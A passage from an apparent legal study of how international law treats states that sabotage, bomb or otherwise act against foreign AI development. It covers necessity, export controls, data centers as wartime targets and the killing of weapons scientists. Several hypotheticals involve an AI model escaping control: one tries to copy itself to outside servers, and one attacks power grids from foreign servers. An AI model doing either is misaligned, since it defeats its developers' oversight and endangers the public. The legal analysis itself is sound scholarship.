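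Australia might also want an ally with greater cyber capabilities to act for it. Lawyers disagree about whether a state that has not suffered the breach may take countermeasures. James Crawford, who led the Commission's work on the Articles, proposed in 2000 to allow this in some cases, but several influential governments objected, and Article 54 leaves the question open. Estonia's president said in 2019 that states may take countermeasures to support an injured state, while France said the same year that they may not.

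States have sometimes acted in this way without using the name. In 1978 the United States banned trade with Uganda over atrocities against Ugandans, not over any injury to itself. In a 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held that states owe all other states a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. An argument for collective action against reckless AI development might start from that opinion. If states owed a similar duty to control dangerous AI, any government could complain of a breach, but whether it could respond with sabotage would still be disputed.

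### Necessity and the dams on the Danube

The plea of necessity looks better suited to AI because it does not require an earlier breach by the target. In 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker, ran aground off Cornwall and spilled oil that threatened the English coast. Britain tried other remedies, then bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. The ship was outside British waters, but no state protested. Britain offered no legal justification, though the Commission later used the episode to illustrate necessity. The oil, like a runaway AI system, was dangerous without anyone intending harm.

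Article 25 makes the plea of necessity hard to use. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and must not seriously impair an essential interest of another state or of the international community. A state cannot plead necessity if the rule it broke excludes that plea, or if the state contributed substantially to the emergency.

The Court applied these conditions when Hungary tried to justify abandoning the Danube dams. Hungary said the project threatened Budapest's drinking water and the plants and animals of the river plain. The Court readily accepted that these were essential interests, since an interest can be essential even if the state's existence is not at stake. But it found the danger too uncertain, and held that the "mere apprehension of a possible 'peril'" was not enough. A committee of Hungary's own academy of sciences had said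 that a reliable forecast would require at least five years of monitoring after the works at Gabčíkovo were complete.

The judges added that a danger far in the future can count as imminent if the state shows that it is "not thereby any less certain and inevitable". A state worried about superintelligence could therefore invoke necessity years before a disaster, which most readings of self-defense do not allow, but it would need much better evidence that the disaster was coming. Many experts do not share MIRI's expectation of catastrophe, so a court would struggle to call it inevitable.

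The standard cannot require complete certainty, because a state that pleads necessity acts before the harm occurs. The Commission accepted that some scientific uncertainty may remain if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril, which is a less strict test than "certain and inevitable" suggests. A laboratory's own failed safety tests could meet the Commission's standard even if outside experts disagreed about how likely a disaster was.

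Hungary's plea also failed two other conditions. Hungary had alternatives, such as adding gravel to the riverbed or treating the river water for Budapest, and their higher cost did not matter. It had also helped create the problem by signing the treaty, asking to slow the works in 1983 and to speed them up in 1989, and then suspending them three months later. Hungary accepted that even a successful plea would not have freed it from paying compensation.

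### Recent national positions on cyber emergencies

Governments have recently shown more interest in necessity because hackers often hide who they are. A countermeasure requires a responsible state, whereas a state can plead necessity against criminals or an unknown attacker. CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* collects the positions of eight governments, all of which accept that the plea can apply to cyber operations. Japan, Sweden and Switzerland mostly restate the general rule. The others are more specific:

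- The Netherlands (2019) counts electricity, water and banking as essential interests. The loss of almost the whole internet or severe shocks to financial markets might qualify as serious enough, without physical damage, but the harm must be imminent and objectively verifiable.
- France (2019) would consider the plea against a serious and imminent cyberattack that falls short of an armed attack. Its response would have to remain peaceful.
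- Germany (2021) would require less grave a peril when the threatened interest is more important to the basic functioning of the state. A state may act before it knows who is behind an operation, but should keep trying to find out.
- Norway (2021) would allow a state, under certain conditions, to disrupt an unlawful cyber operation that runs through a third country, even if this violates that country's sovereignty.
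- The Czech Republic (2024) accepts the plea before anyone has assessed the full damage, but wants the peril clearly established on the evidence available.

The German and Norwegian positions would be useful if an escaped AI system were attacking power grids from servers in several countries. The victim state could disable those servers without first proving which government, if any, was to blame. But these positions concern cyber operations that are happening or about to happen, and neither treats the training of a model as such an emergency. Lahmann (2023), in *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*, also warns that doctrinal questions remain unresolved even though more states acknowledge the plea.

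### Would necessity excuse the corrupted data?

The plea of necessity matters for the corrupted data only if the operation breaches sovereignty or the rule against intervention. If it does, the result differs between the two settings.

| Condition | Dominance setting | Loss-of-control setting |
|---|---|---|
| Essential interest | Met, since national security is at stake | Met, since lives and infrastructure are at stake |
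| Grave and imminent peril | Not met, because the rival has no plan to attack | Possibly met, with strong evidence from inside the laboratory |
| Only way to prevent it | Not met while talks, export controls and better defenses remain | Doubtful, because the developers may respond to a warning |
| No serious harm to others' essential interests | Doubtful, because the program may be vital to the rival's security | Easier to meet, because the rival is also in danger |
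| No substantial contribution to the peril | Doubtful if the state is racing to build the same technology | Doubtful for the same reason |

In the dominance setting, the saboteur has to show a grave peril by arguing that the model could decide which country dominates the other. But if the model is that important, ruining it would also seriously impair the rival's essential interests, which counts against the plea of necessity. The saboteur could argue that no country has an essential interest in dominating others, but the rival would answer that it wants the model for defense.

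In the loss-of-control setting, corrupting the data could make the model less predictable. It is hard to describe an act that might increase the peril as the only way to prevent it. An operation that paused the training run without damaging anything would be much easier to defend.

Suppose a government obtains test results showing that a foreign model has tried to copy itself to outside servers. It warns the laboratory and the host government, and neither replies. Training will resume in two days with greater access to the internet, and cyber specialists can block it for a week. If the evidence is sound, the government can credibly plead necessity for the week-long block. It should use the time to negotiate and expect to pay compensation for the lost computing time. A state with no advanced AI program of its own would have the strongest claim, because nobody could accuse it of starting the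 AI race.

### Why necessity does not excuse force

Article 26 bars a state from using any of the excuses in the Articles to justify breaching a peremptory norm, such as the prohibition of aggression. This is an obstacle to justifying either wrecking the equipment or firing the missile. A government whose missile killed twelve people at a foreign data center could not avoid responsibility by proving that it met every condition for necessity in Article 25.

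Necessity is easier to argue for the wrecked equipment, because wrecking it may be too minor a use of force to breach a peremptory norm. Roberto Ago, who led the Commission's earlier work on state responsibility, left open in 1980 whether necessity might excuse limited operations on foreign territory that fall short of aggression. Belgium argued in 1999 that necessity could justify NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, but the International Court of Justice never ruled on the point.

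The argument still faces a serious difficulty, because the UN Charter already deals with emergencies through self-defense and the Security Council. If a state that failed to meet the conditions for self-defense could use force anyway by pleading necessity, those conditions would mean very little. The Commission said that Article 25 was not meant to cover matters that the rules on force already regulate. A cyber operation that destroyed a data center's cooling system would therefore need a justification under the Charter if it counted as force. An operation that only switched the cooling off for an hour and caused no damage might not count as force, and the plea would then be available.

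The *Torrey Canyon* is not a counterexample, because Britain bombed an abandoned wreck that belonged to a private company and lay in no other state's territory. A data center in Shanghai would be on Chinese territory and full of engineers.

### Export controls, visas and investment

Retorsion avoids all these conditions because it breaks no rule and so needs no legal excuse. A state can use it without an earlier breach, an imminent danger or convincing evidence. After the break-in at its portal, Australia could have stopped buying OpenAI's services without proving that the United States had done anything wrong.

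The most important example for AI is the American ban on selling advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022. Like the American embargo on Nicaragua, it does not breach the customary rule against intervention. But a trade restriction can still breach a treaty. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the Nicaragua embargo violated the two countries' treaty of friendship and commerce.

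WTO rules might do the same for chips. They generally prohibit bans on exports to other members, and China filed a complaint against the American controls in December 2022. The United States relies on an exception for essential security interests. It covers goods that supply a military, so it fits chips for China's armed forces better than chips for a shopping website. It also covers measures taken during war or another emergency in international relations. The United States insists that each country decides for itself when the exception applies, but in 2019 a WTO panel ruled that judges can review part of that decision.

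A Chinese victory before a WTO panel might change little. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of its members, so a government that loses can leave the case unresolved by appealing.

The chip controls also apply to some products that foreign companies make with American technology, so a Taiwanese manufacturer may have to obey American rules about a sale from Taiwan to China. China and other critics raise a separate objection to this, that the United States is regulating business outside its borders. The United States says it is entitled to attach conditions to the use of its technology.

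Visa bans rarely cause such problems, since states are generally free to decide which foreigners to admit. In 2020 the United States barred some Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. But it has promised the UN to let foreign diplomats reach its headquarters in New York, so it could not lawfully keep a Chinese delegate out of a meeting there simply to hinder China's AI program.

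Limits on new investment are usually lawful too. Since January 2025, the United States has restricted American investment in certain Chinese companies that work on AI and advanced chips. But a government that forces an existing foreign investor to sell its shares might breach any investment treaty it has with the investor's home country.

Retorsion works only for a state that has something its rival needs. The United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan can withhold chips or the machines that make them. Most countries have no comparable leverage, including many that would be least open to the objection that they helped create the danger if they ever pleaded necessity.

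## Data centers as targets in wartime

If a state bombed a rival's data center, the attack would start an international armed conflict, even if it breached the UN Charter. Humanitarian law would then govern both states' choice of targets. A cyber operation that wrecked the center's equipment might also start an armed conflict, but one that only corrupted its data probably would not. The Tallinn Manual experts were divided on whether Stuxnet did enough damage to start one.

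Lawyers now have real attacks on data centers to examine. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by CEOBS, a British group that studies the environmental effects of war, cites a conservative count of 27 wartime attacks by October 17, 2026. Most drew attention only that year, although Russia had fired cruise missiles at Ukrainian government data centers in 2022.

### What makes an object a lawful target

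The main treaty on targeting is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia, Ukraine and China have joined it, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. Customary law still binds those three to distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack, the rules that matter most here. The US Defense Department also accepts the Protocol's definition of a military objective in its law of war manual.

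Distinction means that a state may attack military objectives but not civilian objects. Under Article 52(2) of the Protocol, an object is a military objective only if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. A warehouse may be a military objective while an army stores drone parts there and stop being one once the army has left for good.

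In Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (2026), Michael Schmitt argues that civilian infrastructure, unlike a fighter jet, is never military by nature. A commercial data center therefore usually becomes a target through its present use or its purpose, meaning the enemy's intended future use of it. The attacker must also judge each object separately, so if Ukraine's army uses one data center, Russia can't treat the whole Ukrainian cloud industry as a military objective.

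Proportionality may still rule out an attack on a military objective. The attacker must not strike if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. It must also take all feasible precautions, such as verifying what the building is for, using a smaller weapon or attacking when few people are at work. Under the prevailing view, an attacker that doubts whether an object is military must treat it as civilian.

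### The strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, the day after Israel and the United States attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. The strikes started fires and cut power, and the firefighting caused further damage. A third center, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterward, apparently by a drone that struck nearby. It is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the center.

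Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, reports that people in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and that Amazon's centers there were still not working normally on March 11. *Bombing Clouds*, Buzatu's 2026 paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation, reports that payment, transport and logistics services were also affected. Amazon expected full restoration to take months, according to SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut.

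American and Israeli forces reportedly struck at least two data centers in Tehran, one of them linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. On March 11, a missile hit a data center belonging to Iran's state-run Bank Sepah, according to Georgia Tech. At the end of March, Iranian state media named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other American companies as targets.

Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guard had attacked Amazon data centers "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Taken literally, this means that Iran bombed the centers to find out whether they were military, which an attacker has to establish beforehand. In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, an article on the blog Opinio Juris, Moffet and Travers report a more conventional Iranian claim, that the centers were already supporting such work. That argument would be valid if Iran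 had evidence, but it has published none.

Amazon supplies cloud services to the American military. Klonowska and Schmitt explain that this does not make every Amazon building a target, because the particular building has to serve the military. American rules generally keep military data inside the United States or on American bases. They think any armed forces that used the Gulf centers were more likely running AI systems that need fast responses than storing files.

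Moffet and Travers nevertheless call the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. Klonowska and Schmitt say that the strikes were unlawful if the centers had no military use, but that too little is public for a definitive judgment. Buzatu and *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), also accept that a commercial data center can become a military objective, but find no public proof that these centers had become one. Klonowska and Schmitt's more cautious conclusion is better supported, because the war crime of attacking civilian objects requires intent and a lack of public evidence does not show what Iranian commanders believed, although their government's own explanation counts against them.

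These analyses also disagree about backups. Cloud companies keep copies of data at several sites, so an attacker may gain little by destroying one site. UNIDIR would ignore the copies when deciding whether an attack offers a definite military advantage. Klonowska and Schmitt think the advantage is still definite but may be small, which makes serious civilian harm harder to justify. Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu of West Point, suggests that an attack may offer no qualifying advantage if copies exist elsewhere. Much of this dispute doesn't apply to an attack on a large training cluster, because a developer can copy files far more easily than it can replace tens of thousands of chips.

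### A center that trains frontier models

A data center that trains frontier models, the most advanced AI models of their time, may serve no outside customers. Whether it is a military objective depends on its use at the time of the attack.

| What the center is doing | Link to military action | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model for the armed forces | Present use, or a purpose that the attacker can prove | Military objective |
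| Running a finished model for military planners | Present use | Military objective |
| Training a commercial model that an army might later adopt | Only possible | Disputed, but probably civilian |
| Standing idle after training a model that now runs elsewhere | Only past | Civilian |

Commercial training causes the most disagreement. Schmitt argues that an object qualifies as a military objective by purpose only if reliable evidence would lead a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will put it to military use. It is not enough that the object could be used that way. Schmitt gives the example of ordinary electronic components in a warehouse, which could go into drones but remain civilian until the military buys them or someone commits them to military production. A half-trained model with no military customer is in much the same position.

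Alcala and Nasu read "purpose" more broadly and think data centers may be lawful targets even when no armed force is using them. In their view, a contract for military use can be sufficient evidence of the enemy's intentions, and exceptionally powerful computers might be lawful targets because an army could use them for battlefield simulations. Their example is El Capitan, an American supercomputer that supports nuclear weapons simulations.

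The practical argument for the broad reading is that a state at war shouldn't have to wait until a dangerous weapon is in use. But El Capitan belongs to a government weapons laboratory, and if computing power alone were enough to make a site a target, every large AI cluster in a country could become one on the first day of a war. Alcala and Nasu warn against presuming that data centers are lawful targets, and still require that an attack offer a definite military advantage. Schmitt's demand for evidence of intended use is the better safeguard, because almost any advanced computer has some military potential.

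Evidence of military plans can change whether a data center is a lawful target. In the earlier example of the 90-day training run, the rival's armed forces plan to use the model. If the two states are already fighting, those plans are good evidence of the center's purpose, though they would not justify starting a war.

The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission considered whether Ethiopia could lawfully bomb a power station in 2000 while Eritrea was still testing it. The Commission held that a state need not wait until an object is in use before attacking it, if the object's purpose is to contribute to military action. But an unfinished model's abilities are often harder to predict than a power station's output. If nobody can tell whether the model will be useful, or the war is likely to end before it is finished, the military advantage of destroying the data center may be too speculative.

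The legal case for attacking a data center can disappear once training ends. According to Klonowska and Schmitt, a center is not a lawful target merely because it once trained a model that the military now uses elsewhere. An attacker would therefore gain most by striking before the training run ends, when it may have the least evidence of military use.

A model's imminent escape from its developers' control does not contribute to the rival's military action, and preventing a disaster is not in itself a military advantage. Unless it also has a military role, a data center running the model therefore remains a civilian object, and bombing it would violate humanitarian law even during a lawful war of self-defense.

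### One military tenant among many

If one of a data center's hundred customers is an air force that uses the servers to select targets, the whole building is a military objective under the majority view, however small the air force's share. If the site has several separate buildings, only those the air force uses qualify. Schmitt holds the minority view that the rest of a single building stays civilian if the attacker can identify the military part and hit only that part.

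Governments and lawyers disagree about how to treat an attack on a data center that an air force shares with 99 civilian customers. The United States and Israel hold that the attacker need not count damage to the civilian customers' servers, because those servers are part of the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, would count that damage and require the attacker to look for a less harmful method. The attacker might then have to cut off the air force's access with a cyber operation instead of firing a missile. Under both views, the attacker must count harm to civilians inside the building and damage to neighboring buildings.

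Moffet and Travers go further, arguing that strikes on shared data centers risk being indiscriminate because a missile can't hit only particular servers. They rely partly on a *Tallinn Manual* rule about cyberattacks, where an attacker may have more precise tools. But if the building itself is a military objective, a missile aimed at it has a specific military target. Their concern about hospitals and water systems fits better under the rule of proportionality, which could still forbid the strike.

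An attacker may not know who a data center's tenants are. Buzatu points out that cloud companies move work between sites and hide their systems from outsiders for security reasons. Presuming that every shared center is civilian could protect military operations, while treating every shared center as military would ignore the rule on doubt. Intelligence that the air force used the building last month might also be out of date.

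### Hospitals, banks and power

An attacker must count the civilian deaths and injuries it can foresee, including indirect ones. If a strike shuts down hospital software and patients die, their deaths count in the same way as deaths from the explosion. So do illnesses caused by cutting power to a water-treatment plant. Moffet and Travers add that some strikes might breach the separate rule protecting objects that civilians need to survive, because software now controls much of the water supply.

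A banking outage carries much less legal weight. Under the approach that Klonowska and Schmitt describe, difficulty reaching an account is an inconvenience that matters legally only if it leads to physical harm such as severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether a system's loss of function can count by itself. The narrow approach gives attackers a clearer rule, but it could exclude the harm to a whole city that goes weeks without wages or card payments.

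These effects are hard to foresee because companies seldom disclose which services depend on which building. The effects of fires are also uncertain. CEOBS notes that data centers are often in populated areas and that little is known about the pollution that attacks on them cause.

A dedicated training center is different because civilian services such as hospitals do not depend on an unfinished model. If the missile strike in the fourth hypothetical operation happened during a war and hit a military objective, the main civilian harm might be the deaths of the twelve staff, assuming they had kept their civilian protection. Whether that harm was excessive would depend on the military value of stopping the training and on whether the attacker could have struck when the building was empty.

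### Is civilian data an object?

A missile destroys servers, which are certainly objects, but a cyber operation can delete or corrupt data without damaging anything physical. CCDCOE's *Scenario 12* considers whether the rules on attacking objects cover military data, essential civilian datasets and propaganda. Most of the Tallinn experts thought data is not an object, and Israel agrees. France holds that the principle of distinction protects civilian content such as bank and medical records.

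A state at war could corrupt a civilian laboratory's training data without breaking the ban on attacking civilian objects if data is not legally an object and the operation caused no physical harm. If data is an object, the operation would be unlawful unless the dataset was a military objective. UNIDIR raises the possibility that data in shared centers could be a military objective, and a dataset that an army was using to train a targeting system could realistically qualify.

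The French position makes more sense for AI developers, whose trained models may be worth far more than the disks that hold them. A chapter in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* avoids the dispute by relying on Article 57(1) of the Protocol, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. This duty could restrain data corruption that doesn't qualify as an attack, but it gives commanders much less precise guidance than a ban would.

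### Bombing the enemy's economy

The United States treats objects that support an enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability" as lawful targets. The usual example is oil that a country exports to pay for its war. The same reasoning could cover a data center with no military customers if its earnings helped fund the government.

Schmitt writes that most states and commentators reject this view, and he agrees with them. Almost every productive business helps sustain a war in some way, so the view could make most of an economy targetable. Whether lost revenue weakens an army also depends on markets and later budget decisions. In the Eritrean power-station case, the Claims Commission treated pressure to end the war as a military advantage, but Schmitt objects that this reading removes the word "military" from the test.

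The American position is also risky for the United States, which has more large data centers than any other country. An enemy could cite American doctrine to justify bombing a data center used only to run a paid chatbot service.

Russia has mostly justified its recent strikes by claiming that the targets had military uses, which is the stronger kind of argument. Russia's defense ministry said that two data centers in Kyiv provided internet service to Ukraine's armed forces (Xinhua, *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military*, 2026). If this is true, the centers could be lawful targets, subject to the rules on proportionality and precautions.

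In October, Ukrainian drones disabled several modules at the largest data center of the Russian technology company Yandex, according to a statement by the drones' manufacturer, reported in Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). To justify the strike, Ukraine would need similar evidence that the Russian military was using the center or was about to. On the majority view, disrupting Russia's economy would not be enough. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines both countries' justifications and four major legal questions that the attacks raise.

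### What the defender must do

States must also take feasible steps, which lawyers call passive precautions, to protect civilians under their control from enemy attacks. In *Data Centers at War* (October 2026), Klonowska and Schmitt stress that peacetime decisions about where to build data centers and how to protect them may determine the danger to civilians once a war starts.

Their March article describes several ways to reduce that danger. A state can keep military work out of centers that serve civilians, as South Korea does with its Defense Integrated Data Center. If it needs a commercial provider, it can use physically separate facilities, such as the self-contained modules that Amazon supplies to the Pentagon. If neither is feasible, it can at least avoid putting military data alongside health or banking data.

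Moffet and Travers take the stricter view that states must physically separate civilian data centers from military ones, just as they must keep munitions factories out of residential areas. Klonowska and Schmitt give more weight to feasibility, and note Israel's argument that its own data centers can't match the computing power of commercial clouds. Buzatu would accept strict compartmentalization where full separation is not feasible. Buzatu also proposes talks modeled on the Montreux Document, a 2008 statement of states' obligations when they hire private military companies. UNIDIR adds that states and companies still have to agree on who should take which precautions.

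Armies that want the same frontier models as everyone else would find it hard to separate military from civilian computing completely. Separating large training runs from consumer services is more practical, and it fits Hendrycks and his co-authors' advice to build the largest centers far from cities. A government might still resist, because an isolated military center is easier for an enemy to identify and attack lawfully. Hiding military computing among hospitals' servers would put civilians at risk, and the attacker would still have to take the harm to civilians into account.

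Military computing can also run in a neutral country. UNIDIR warns that an enemy might then strike there and spread the war, although the enemy would need a separate legal basis for using force against the host. A small country with large data centers, such as the United Arab Emirates, could lower that risk by refusing foreign military work, but it would lose some revenue and perhaps some goodwill from the ally that wanted the service.

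## Killing or capturing scientists and engineers

A state that bombs a data center may kill engineers without aiming at any of them. Foreign agents may instead target a particular scientist. It is very hard to imagine a lawful killing of this kind in peacetime. During a war, its legality depends on whether the scientist belongs to the armed forces and, if not, on how closely their work is tied to the fighting.

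### The right to life in peacetime

Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with more than 170 parties, prohibits states from arbitrarily depriving anyone of life. The United States, Israel and Iran are parties. China has signed but not ratified the treaty, but customary international law also prohibits arbitrary killing.

The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, monitors the treaty. Its interpretations carry weight but do not bind states. Under its *General comment No. 36* (2019), a state may kill intentionally only if this is strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat. Police may shoot a gunman who is about to kill a hostage, but not an escaping prisoner who poses no serious and imminent danger. A scientist whose model might be dangerous next year is much more like the prisoner.

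Governments disagree about whether the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers killings abroad. The Covenant requires each state to respect the rights of individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States maintains in *Observations of the United States of America* (2015) that a person must meet both conditions. On that reading, American agents who killed a scientist in Shanghai would not violate the Covenant.

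Harold Koh argued against this position in a 2010 US State Department memo, which leaked in 2014. He pointed out that the Covenant would then not prohibit a state from torturing a person abroad, even one under the state's total control. The Human Rights Committee requires only one of the two conditions. Amnesty International (2021) quotes the Committee's decision in *López Burgos v. Uruguay* that it would be "unconscionable" to let a state do abroad what it could not do at home.

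The committee now also counts people whose lives a state's activities affect in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner", a test that an assassination easily meets. Christof Heyns and Yuval Shany, who worked on the text, told Just Security that the committee had already taken this approach to American drone strikes.

The European Court of Human Rights moved in a similar direction in *Carter v. Russia* (2021), when it held Russia responsible for poisoning Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer, in London. A British court had earlier called killing by force "the ultimate exercise of physical control over another human being". According to ECHR Blog (2021), *Carter* makes a state responsible for a killing it caused, in a sense regardless of whether it controlled the territory or the victim.

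The word "and" gives the American reading some support, but the result is strange, since a state would owe less to a foreigner it shot abroad than to one it arrested at home. The reading also gives American officials less freedom than it seems to. Just Security argues that the United States accepts that customary human rights law applies abroad, whatever its position on the treaty.

### The wrong done to the scientist's country

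Killing someone on another state's territory without its consent also violates that state's sovereignty, and probably the ban on force. Some lawyers think killing one person is too small an act to count as force. Henning Büttner disagrees in Völkerrechtsblog's *One man’s martyr is another man’s malignant nuclear missile designer*, which analyses the 2020 killing of the Iranian scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. He notes that the attackers used gunfire and explosives, planned carefully, and apparently meant to change Iran's policy by killing an eminent government scientist. But he doubts that one death amounts to an armed attack. If it does not, the victim's state may take non-forcible countermeasures but may not respond with force, such as missile strikes.

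The killers may also face trial for murder. In 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland, and a photographer on board drowned. New Zealand convicted two of the agents of manslaughter, and France apologized and paid the country $7 million.

Abducting a scientist instead of killing them is still unlawful. After Israeli agents seized the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960, the Security Council asked Israel to make appropriate reparation to Argentina, but Israel kept Eichmann and tried him. In 1992 the US Supreme Court allowed the trial of a Mexican doctor whom kidnappers had brought across the border. These cases show that a court may still try someone who was abducted, but an AI scientist would usually have committed no crime to be tried for.

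A state that held the scientist secretly for questioning would commit an enforced disappearance, which the UN Human Rights Committee treats as a violation of the right to life even if the prisoner survives. The dispute over whether a state's human rights duties apply abroad matters less here, because custody puts the prisoner under the captor's control. *López Burgos* concerned a trade unionist whom Uruguayan agents kidnapped in Buenos Aires. In wartime, a state may hold captured enemy officers as prisoners of war, but it may intern civilians only for serious security reasons.

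### When a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities

Once an armed conflict exists, each side may attack members of the other's armed forces at any time, unless they have surrendered or are prisoners, wounded or otherwise out of action. It may not attack civilians, except "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". The treaties do not define that phrase. The ICRC published guidance in 2009, after years of meetings at which experts failed to agree on several points. Under it, a civilian's act must meet three criteria:

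1. **Threshold of harm.** The act is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects.
2. **Direct causation.** The act, or a specific military operation of which it is an integral part, is likely to cause that harm in one causal step.
3. **Belligerent nexus.** The act is designed to support one side by harming the other.

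Weapons research usually fails the second criterion. A scientist who designs a missile adds to the army's capacity to do harm, but someone else must manufacture the missile and decide to fire it. For this reason, the ICRC classifies research and design, factory work and most transport as indirect participation. A civilian who drives ammunition to a gun crew at the front is taking a direct part in hostilities, while one who drives it from the factory to a port is not. Factory work is indirect even if the army could not fight without it, since the army could not fight without food either.

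According to a footnote, experts at the meetings generally regarded civilian weapons scientists as protected, but some wondered whether this held in extreme situations, when one person's expertise might decide the outcome of a war. They gave the example of nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War.

### Are a few weapons designers different?

Hays Parks, an American military lawyer who took part in the meetings, had argued in 1990 that scientists who worked on radar and rockets during the Second World War were "far more combatants than civilians". As a rule of thumb, he suggested that if a government exempts a person from military service because their civilian work is worth more to the war, the enemy may be entitled to attack them.

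Michael Schmitt, another participant, makes a related argument in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025). He argues that completing a nuclear weapon causes military harm because the weapon limits what the enemy's army dares to do even if nobody fires it. Schmitt would ask whether the scientist's role is indispensable, how advanced the program is, and whether the person belongs to the program or does general research that is useful to it. In doubtful cases, he favors finding direct participation, partly because this gives civilians a reason to keep away from the fighting.

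Some practice from the Second World War supports this view. In 1943 British bombers attacked housing at Peenemünde, Germany's rocket research center, partly to kill the engineers. They killed one leading engineer, Walter Thiel, and several hundred foreign laborers. But the British were also bombing whole cities, so their conduct is a poor guide to present law. In December 1944 the American agent Moe Berg attended a lecture in Zurich by the physicist Werner Heisenberg, with orders to shoot him if Germany seemed close to a bomb. Berg heard nothing to suggest that it was and let him live. Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but a more nervous agent might have concluded otherwise and killed Heisenberg.

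Several experts at the ICRC's 2006 meeting insisted that lawyers had agreed since the Second World War that even nuclear weapons experts keep their protection from attack. Marten Zwanenburg, a professor of military law, recounts this in the Lieber Institute's *Select IHL Issues Arising from the Israel-Iran Conflict* (2025) and adds that an individual scientist today arguably contributes less than Robert Oppenheimer did. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* (2025), Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann call the American position that key weapons scientists are "quasi-combatants" a minority view.

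Schmitt's criticism of the one-step test is persuasive in the case of a person who assembles roadside bombs near the battlefield. Military experts at the meetings could not accept that such a person is as safe from attack as a factory worker. But a roadside bomb may explode within days of being assembled, while a weapon under development may never work. The ICRC's approach to research is also easier to apply honestly, because an attacker can observe what someone is doing more reliably than it can predict whether their knowledge will decide a war.

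Lawyers disagree about how long a scientist who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack. On a narrow view, the loss ends when the hostile act ends, so an attacker could not lawfully kill the scientist asleep at home. On a broader view, someone who works on the weapon every day does not regain protection overnight.

Scientists who serve in the armed forces are lawful targets even if they only write code, so this dispute does not apply to them. If a civilian scientist is inside a laboratory that is a military objective, the attacker may strike the laboratory but must count the scientist's death when judging proportionality. The attacker may not use the building as a pretext for killing civilian staff.

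### The killings of Iranian scientists

Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four people whom Iran or press reports linked to the country's nuclear work: Masoud Alimohammadi, Majid Shahriari, Darioush Rezaeinejad and Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan. Three died in bombings and one in a shooting. A fifth target, the scientist Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a bomb attack on his car. Iran blamed Israel and the United States. Israel neither admitted responsibility nor offered a legal justification. The United States denied involvement and condemned the killing of Roshan.

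In 2018 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, told an audience to remember the name of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the suspected head of Iran's nuclear weapons work. On November 27, 2020, attackers killed Fakhrizadeh on a road outside Tehran, apparently with a remotely operated machine gun. The International Bar Association's human rights institute condemned the killing and reported that his bodyguards were seriously injured (IBAHRI 2020). The European Union called the killing a criminal act. Agnès Callamard, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, said that a targeted killing abroad, outside an armed conflict, violates both human rights law and the UN Charter (reported by Israel National News).

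Fakhrizadeh may have been a member of Iran's armed forces, but that would have made him a lawful target only in an armed conflict. Büttner saw no sign that Iran was close to completing a weapon, and concluded that the killing was probably arbitrary even if Fakhrizadeh ran a weapons program.

Israel ended its silence on June 13, 2025, when Netanyahu said in a speech, "We targeted Iran's leading nuclear scientists working on the Iranian bomb" (quoted in Middle East Eye, *Israel's war on Iran is crime of aggression, not legal self-defence*, 2025). The Israeli military said it had killed nine senior scientists and experts, and within days reports put the number at 14 or more. Abbasi was among those killed.

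Israel made its legal case later, in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Operation “Rising Lion”* (2026). It says that some of the scientists belonged to Iran's armed forces. The others worked for a research organization in Iran's defense ministry, and Israel argues that they were taking a direct part in hostilities because they had "exceptional, necessary expertise" and were using it to achieve a "pivotal effect" on the conflict. This wording closely follows the ICRC's footnote, but it presents as a rule what some experts had raised as a question.

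These deaths are more useful as evidence of customary law than the earlier ones because Israel has been open about them, so other states can accept or reject its legal claim. Iran's Foreign Ministry accused Israel of deliberately targeting civilians, as did an official of the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights group, whom Karnavas quotes. Other governments mostly commented on the attack on Iran as a whole, which is weak evidence of how they view the killing of the scientists.

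Scholars disagreed about whether the killings were lawful. Zwanenburg concluded that they seemed to violate humanitarian law, and Dumont and Budelmann considered any deliberate killing of the civilian scientists a war crime. Schmitt leaned toward finding the attacks lawful based on public information, but said he did not have enough facts to decide.

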